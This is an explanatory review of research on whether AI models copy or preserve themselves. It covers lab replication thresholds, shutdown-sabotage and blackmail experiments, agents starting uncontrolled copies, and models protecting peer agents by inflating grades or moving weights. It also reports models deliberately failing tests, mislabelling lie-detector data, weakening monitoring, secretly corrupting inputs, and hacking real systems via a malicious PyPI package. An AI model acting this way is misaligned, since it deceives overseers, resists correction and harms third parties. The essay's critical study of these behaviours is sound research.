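Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy bases the safeguards it requires on a model's abilities. By Palisade's account, the policy initially listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards called ASL-3. The 2024 version demoted replication to a "checkpoint", which doesn't by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication from the abilities the company tracks to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

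A reasonable argument for these changes is that a closed model can't copy itself without first getting hold of its own weights, so guarding the weights and setting thresholds for hacking and automated research may make more sense. A model that could steal its weights, rent computers and evade the authorities would probably cross one of those thresholds first. The argument against the changes is that outsiders can check a specific threshold more easily than a general judgement about risk, and that these companies loosened theirs while models were quickly getting better at copying themselves. Anthropic dropped replication from its thresholds in the same year that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81% in Palisade's test.

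Neither policy covers the Qwen models, which are the ones that copied themselves. Their weights are already public, and no company can recall them.

### What stands between a working copy and a takeover

None of these experiments had the most capable models, the ones people worry about most, copy themselves. Such a model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's data centre. Air and colleagues point out that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real flaws and escaped Anthropic's sandbox, a sealed test environment, but it didn't move any weights. A highly capable model would also need expensive hardware to run its copy, though the small models that copied themselves mostly don't.

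We can also learn little from these tests about how long copies would last. Palisade's targets had no defences, Anthropic's had no logins, and researchers who build targets to measure copying have no reason to defend them. In a takeover, people would disconnect machines, fix flaws and use their own AI to look for the copies. To test how well a worm would survive that, someone would have to run one against a team of experienced defenders for several weeks and count the machines it still held at the end.

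The copies used the machines they took only to spread further. In METR's rogue replication scenario, an AI would also have to earn money and hide from the authorities, which none of the copies had to do. A takeover might not require copying, so a model that failed every one of these tests could still be dangerous.

An AI that copies itself when instructed to hasn't shown that it has its own goal of spreading. Each machine in Palisade's chain across three continents received the researchers' original prompt along with the model's weights, and each copy continued the chain because it was following that prompt. If the prompt had been to answer questions about cooking, the same model on the same machine would have done that instead.

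## Tests of whether AI models try to preserve themselves

In experiments since 2024, AI models have sabotaged shutdown commands, blackmailed a fictional employee and copied themselves to new servers. The models might have been protecting a task they were given or playing a role learned from stories about AI, though Harari and Hinton take results like these as proof that AI wants to survive.

A single transcript rarely tells us which explanation is right, because the model does the same thing in each case. Researchers can learn more by changing the test, since the explanations lead to different predictions:

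| Change to the test | A survival drive | A means to a given goal | An acted part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can finish its task before the shutdown | It still resists | It stops resisting | It resists if the scene still resembles a story about a rebellious AI |
| The instructions put shutdown ahead of the task | Some resistance remains | It stops resisting | It probably plays an obedient assistant |
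| Shutdown means permanent deletion, not a pause | It resists more | Nothing changes, if either would stop the task | It resists more, because the scene is more dramatic |
| Something else faces removal instead of the model | It stops resisting | Nothing changes, if the task would suffer equally | It resists if its character is loyal or protective |

The explanation that a model is playing a character is the hardest to test. A character can want almost anything, so we can't predict much without knowing something about the character. More than one explanation can also be true of the same model.

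### Orders to succeed at all costs

In 2024, Apollo Research ran one of the first of these experiments to become famous. According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers told a model to advance renewable energy around the world, added that "Nothing else matters", and ordered it to achieve its goal "at all cost". The model then read an email saying that the company had lost interest in renewable energy and was replacing the model. The email also explained how the model could copy itself to the new server.

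Copying itself was an obvious way for the model to follow the researchers' order. The test is therefore good evidence of a capability, which is how Apollo described it, but weak evidence of a survival drive. A useful comparison would be to repeat the test with an email saying that the replacement would also promote renewable energy. A model that cared only about its goal would then have no reason to copy itself, but a model with a survival drive still would.

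Anthropic's 2025 blackmail tests came closer to this comparison. A model working for a fictional company read in its emails that the company planned to replace it, and that an employee who stood in its way was having an affair. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University study of self-preservation, reports that the threat of replacement alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour. A conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction was also enough to make models leak confidential documents. The first result is evidence that loyalty to an assigned goal doesn't explain all of the harmful behaviour, but a model playing the part of a threatened AI might behave the same way.

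Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that tests could understate the danger. But the researchers didn't control which statement the model wrote, so whatever led it to treat the situation as real may also have led it to blackmail.

The scenario also put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that Anthropic acknowledges this in its supplementary material, and that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal. A person might also behave badly in that situation, so the rate of blackmail there is weak evidence of how often it would happen at a real company.

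In 2026 Mia Hopman, Jannes Elstner and colleagues tested models in four more realistic settings where an agent could scheme to preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals. Models almost never schemed, and the only exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which had a rate of 3% in one setting. Scheming rates were sometimes high when the researchers added text designed to encourage independence and strong goals, but text taken from the prompts of real products rarely had that effect. These results make it hard to believe that the models have a strong survival drive and will act on it whenever they get the chance. They are less reassuring about models whose owners tell them to succeed whatever happens.

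### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even when told in advance to allow the shutdown. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that resistance peaked at 97% under explicit instructions not to interfere.

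Researchers at Google DeepMind then built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspected that the model didn't know whether to put the maths or the shutdown first. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the results of 1,000 runs of each version:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model obeyed at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The model knows that a shutdown may come and that it must comply | 84% |
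| The model knows that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| No advance warning, but the shutdown comes after the maths is finished | 100% |

In the first row, Gemini obeyed immediately in 7% of runs. The researchers counted everything else as a failure, including attempts to submit the answers early or save them, so the other 93% weren't necessarily sabotage. In the second version, though, some of the failures were attempts to disable or rename the shutdown script.

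These results closely match what we would expect if the models resisted as a means to a goal they had been given. The resistance disappeared when the researchers clarified the priorities or removed the conflict. With the same clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied fully in 500 runs. These results don't prove that the true rate of resistance is zero, since a model that resisted 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of complying in all 1,000 runs. But a strong survival drive should have produced resistance when the researchers threatened to wipe the model.

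Gemini's reasoning also suggests a kind of acting. In 89% of the failed runs of the second version, the reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may assume the announcement is another puzzle.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance without eliminating it. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording, it also worked less well than their own. Palisade found that telling a model it would never run again modestly increased sabotage among models that already resisted, which is compatible with a weak drive for self-preservation or with the model playing a dramatic character. But by 2026 Palisade's own paper on the experiment was called *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some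 frontier LLMs*. The two groups now disagree much less than the early headlines suggested.

Readers disagreed about whether the DeepMind study's conclusion was reassuring. One objected that an AI which avoids shutdown to finish its maths is doing what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Such an AI doesn't need a lasting wish to survive, because it can work out in each conversation that being shut down would stop it from finishing its task. Better instructions might fix this case, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in a prompt.

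A member of the DeepMind team replied that a goal people give a model for one session is importantly different from a goal the model has in every session. If people can control the first kind, they can also tell the model that obeying a shutdown comes before everything else. The team member found a goal of this kind much less worrying than a long-term goal that nobody chose.

That is a fair distinction, but it helps only if people foresee the conflict. The team member said a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not have stopped the resistance, because the situation was too strange for the model to infer what the user intended.

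### Agents that start extra copies

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves when nobody mentioned copying. They ran 21 models on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run services across many machines, and gave each model ten trials per setting. They concluded that over half the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication.

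In the first setting, the researchers told an agent to keep its workload at a healthy level as requests came in. Starting more copies of a busy service is a normal way to do this. Claude Sonnet 4 started two extra copies in each trial, which was enough, while Qwen2.5-72B averaged 6.6. Starting too many copies wastes money and could crash a system, but it looks more like poor judgement than a wish to copy itself.

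In the second setting, the researchers told the agents that their "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available, while an automated process kept removing copies of it. Some agents set up a separate deployment that the process wouldn't touch, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials. This looks more like self-preservation than the behavior in the first setting, but an engineer with the same instructions might also start another server, without any fear of death. For the closed models, the copies were only of the service. The models themselves ran on their developers' computers and were never in danger.

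An agent with a survival drive should copy itself more when it faces removal. Claude Sonnet 4 never started too many copies in the first setting, but did so in nine of ten trials in the second, where it faced removal. Qwen2.5-72B showed the opposite pattern, starting too many copies in ten trials in the first setting and none in the second. The task also changed between settings, so neither difference can be attributed to the threat alone.

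The researchers tested the effect of threatening shutdown separately in a variation on the first setting. OpenAI's o4-mini had started copies in nine of ten trials. That fell to two of ten when the researchers banned agents from using any of the cluster's resources, and rose to three when they added that failure would lead to shutdown and replacement. Zhang and colleagues call this a tendency to disregard constraints when self-preservation is at stake, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be chance. They also describe the Claude models as obeying the ban, but their results show a clearer case of rule-breaking by Claude Sonnet 4, which started copies in all ten trials with the ban in place and no threat of shutdown.

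### Whether models protect themselves or their work

The most informative experiments compare two situations that differ in only one respect. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to submit analyses before its machine shut down. It could ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls.

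The models took a shortcut of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 in 210 runs. Making success critical had no effect, and adding an existential threat lowered the rate by half a percentage point, whereas a survival drive would be expected to raise it. Models took a permitted shortcut less often when the researchers made it useless. Most models that took the shortcut tried the official procedure first.

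In one blocked task, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 covered a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval, as we'd expect from an agent trying to complete its task. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. Self-preservation had little to do with either decision.

*SurvAIval* gives more support to the idea that models favour themselves. In each of its 142 scenarios, an agent must make a decision about its own future, such as whether to accept deletion or report its own mistakes. Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

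The headline figure uses a broad definition of self-preservation, which includes agents that objected and then complied, and agents that handed the decision back to the human. Handing the decision back accounts for 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases, and many people would call that good behaviour. In about 18% of conversations, an agent showed self-preservation and the desired outcome didn't happen. In some of those, the agent might just have ended the conversation too early.

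The study's matched comparisons are more useful than its average. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test 24% of the time when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, compared with 5% when the score had no such consequence. In another comparison, an agent labelling transcripts to help build a lie detector mislabelled deceptive ones 21% of the time when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and 7% when it would monitor someone else. These differences are hard to explain as loyalty to the task.

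Other comparisons suggest the opposite. When a user asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, the agent showed self-preservation only 10% of the time. That rose to 54% when the memory also held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. Agents also resisted a budget cut more often when it threatened an ordinary piece of software (64%) than when it threatened the agent itself (51%), which is unlike an animal's instinct to protect its own life.

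The researchers also softened the threat from permanent deletion to a restricted mode. Resistance in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3% of conversations, while resistance in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. So there seem to be at least two kinds of resistance, and they respond to different changes. The first kind is consistent with either a weak drive for self-preservation or playing a role, because deletion is both a greater loss than restriction and more dramatic in a story.

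This seems to conflict with the finding in *Instrumental Choices* that existential threats made no difference. But those agents mostly had ordinary jobs, with the threat in the background, while in *SurvAIval* the agent's future was the subject of the conversation. A model might care a little about its future, or act as if it did, mainly when somebody brings it up.

Researchers can also test for favouritism by swapping the model's role. In a benchmark described in *Existential Indifference*, a model judges a proposed software upgrade, either as the current system or as its proposed replacement. Researchers count the model as biased if it invents drawbacks to switching when it is the current system and dismisses the same drawbacks when it is the replacement. People do this too, so a model could have learned it from human writing.

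Developers could also create such a preference by training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned to argue for their own continued operation by citing lost context and unfinished work. The behaviour carried over to new scenarios about shutdown and replacement. In one conversation, the model clearly argued for its survival but neither refused nor deceived anyone. If a model learned to act on such arguments in every kind of situation, it would be hard to tell whether it was playing a role or had a drive to preserve itself, and the difference might not matter to its owners.

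### Models that protect other models

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues report in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that all eight models they tested sometimes protected another AI agent from shutdown, which a survival drive can't directly explain. The researchers gave each model an ordinary task at a fictional company, such as grading the other agent's work, and didn't tell it to protect that agent. The model learned from files about its past dealings with the agent, and that doing the task honestly would lead to the agent's shutdown.

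In tests, models protected another AI agent by inflating grades, disabling shutdown settings and moving the agent's weights to safety. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted colleague in 99.7% of trials. When a task allowed only recent files to be transferred, Gemini 3 Pro changed the date on a weight file so that it would qualify. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly objected openly and argued that its colleague deserved an appeals process.

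Saving the other agent didn't help with the assigned task, so the models weren't doing it simply as a means to that goal. Song also said that the prompts didn't stress the importance of the task. Her team doesn't know why the models did it, but its possible explanations include role-playing and an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training. The fictional company in the test, OpenBrain, shares its name with the leading AI company in *AI 2027*, so a model trained on that forecast may have drawn on its takeover story.

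*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found the same general pattern in five models. It also tested four models on a version in which the other agent was a human employee who might be fired, and they protected the human about as much as the AI. Agents in *SurvAIval* also defended ordinary software. Together, these results are good evidence against the idea that models protect other AIs out of solidarity. They fit better with a general reluctance to get anyone or anything removed.

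Gemini 3 Flash's results in the replication also differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. When the original team ran that model again with the same set-up, its results differed from their first run, perhaps because Google had updated the model. So a rate like 99.7% may apply to only one version of a model, for a few months.

The behaviour would still matter if it came from kindness, because companies increasingly use AI agents to check other agents' work, and a supervisor that inflates grades isn't much use. Confusion doesn't explain the behaviour, at least for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. In 99% of the transcripts where it misbehaved, its output included both an acknowledgement of the conflict with its instructions and a reason for going ahead.

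Models also protected themselves more when another agent was present. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism 1% of the time when alone and 31% of the time when it had a peer. One reason Gemini 3 Flash gave for staying on was that its peer would otherwise have no partner. A survival drive shouldn't depend so heavily on whether a peer is present, but a model might behave this way if it were playing a loyal character.

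### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Such stories persuaded many researchers that conversation with apes was close.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped so too, and called his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky. But when he recorded and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting them. Nim's longest sentence was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange, and he may simply have been signing until food arrived.

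Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has made similar mistakes. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models in language that assumes they have beliefs and desires. They add that many of the researchers belong to a small community that already expects AI to be dangerous, which makes it easier for them to see signs of danger.

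Their best example concerns conflicting instructions. If a model wavers because researchers told it to recommend one dessert and also told it that another is better, nobody considers it a threat to humanity. But when a model is told both to finish a task and to shut down, people treat the same wavering as evidence of a survival drive. The DeepMind results strongly support this criticism. Still, a model in the second case could disable its off switch, which could do harm even if the cause is only confusion about instructions.

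They also compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to play a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves off stage. The comparison is a good reason not to infer that a model has a drive because it acts as if it does. It is a weaker reason to expect safe behaviour, because an actor knows when the play is over, and an AI agent with access to real computers may not.

Later researchers have answered much of the criticism with better experiments. *Instrumental Choices* has control conditions and fixed scoring rules. *SurvAIval* compares its automatic judges with human ones, checks what agents did as well as what they wrote, and defines self-preservation without assuming a motive. Unlike the apparent grammar of apes, which disappeared under Terrace's counting, self-preserving behaviour still appears in these experiments, but it looks rarer in ordinary work and less like a single drive.

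A broader review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), was similarly cautious. It examined 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence with serious limitations, not that the danger is unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting real-world behaviour. The reviewers add that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous behaviour, because no responsible researcher would let a model escape to see whether it would.

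### Misbehaviour on real systems

Anthropic investigated four incidents in 2026 in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It had first needed an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and when that failed it found a free disposable email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

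The theory of instrumental goals predicts that a model would look for money and passwords, and this one did so without any threat of shutdown. But Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, and one abandoned its attack when it realised that the systems were real. An AI that wanted to survive could have used its internet connection in ways that served that goal better. Anthropic attributes the models' behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

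Other incidents in 2026 also have explanations that don't require a survival drive. In August Anthropic reported on Claude agents that sabotaged one another over shared coding work, which agents with competing tasks might do. In October OpenAI described agents that had weakened its monitoring, and suggested that they may have been too persistent. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face built themselves a message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. Agents working on the same problem have an ordinary reason to cooperate.

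Models can also sabotage work because they object to it. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced some of a research project's inputs with zeros and let the run appear successful. It admitted this only when asked directly. The motive looks more like conscience than self-interest, but the people running the project would have been misled either way.

The lack of a survival drive is only partly reassuring. An agent without one can still weaken monitoring because it is too persistent. If it kept going despite attempts to stop it, its owners would have the same problem as if it feared death, at least until the task ended.

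### When a model suspects a test

Nearly all the evidence against a survival drive comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which can distort the results in either direction. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini usually behaves more safely when it notices a test, but sometimes behaves worse because it concludes that the researchers want to see whether it can deceive them.

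Summerfield and colleagues objected in 2025 that models had shown only that they could tell test transcripts from real ones, not that they could realise they were being tested themselves. That objection is weaker now, because in *SurvAIval* two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read called almost every conversation a test. They still showed self-preservation, and telling agents outright that they were being evaluated reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%. So awareness of testing doesn't seem to explain most of that behaviour, although the models might have acted differently if they had believed that deletion was real.

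One way to make a test harder for models to recognize is to build it into real work. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) hid opportunities for sabotage in coding tasks in Google's research software. Gemini models rarely suspected a test, and they didn't scheme unless the prompt encouraged independence or strong goals, or gave them a hidden goal. This is some of the best evidence that the models had no strong drive of their own, though it covers only one company's models and one kind of work.

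Researchers also can't rely on what a model writes about its situation. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had attacked real systems because they thought the internet was a simulation. The company later withdrew that explanation as too confident. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but when researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the context, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

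Anthropic then tested two newer models in a simulated version of the incident. They took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5, and only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation. The test therefore can't show whether they would have stopped on the real internet or found a reason to call it a simulation too.

A model with a survival drive would have reason to accept shutdown whenever it thought its developers were watching, if it expected them to retrain or delete any model that resisted. To do this, it would have to recognise tests reliably and hide its reasoning, which weaker models can't do. Good test results are therefore better evidence about weaker models than about the most capable ones.
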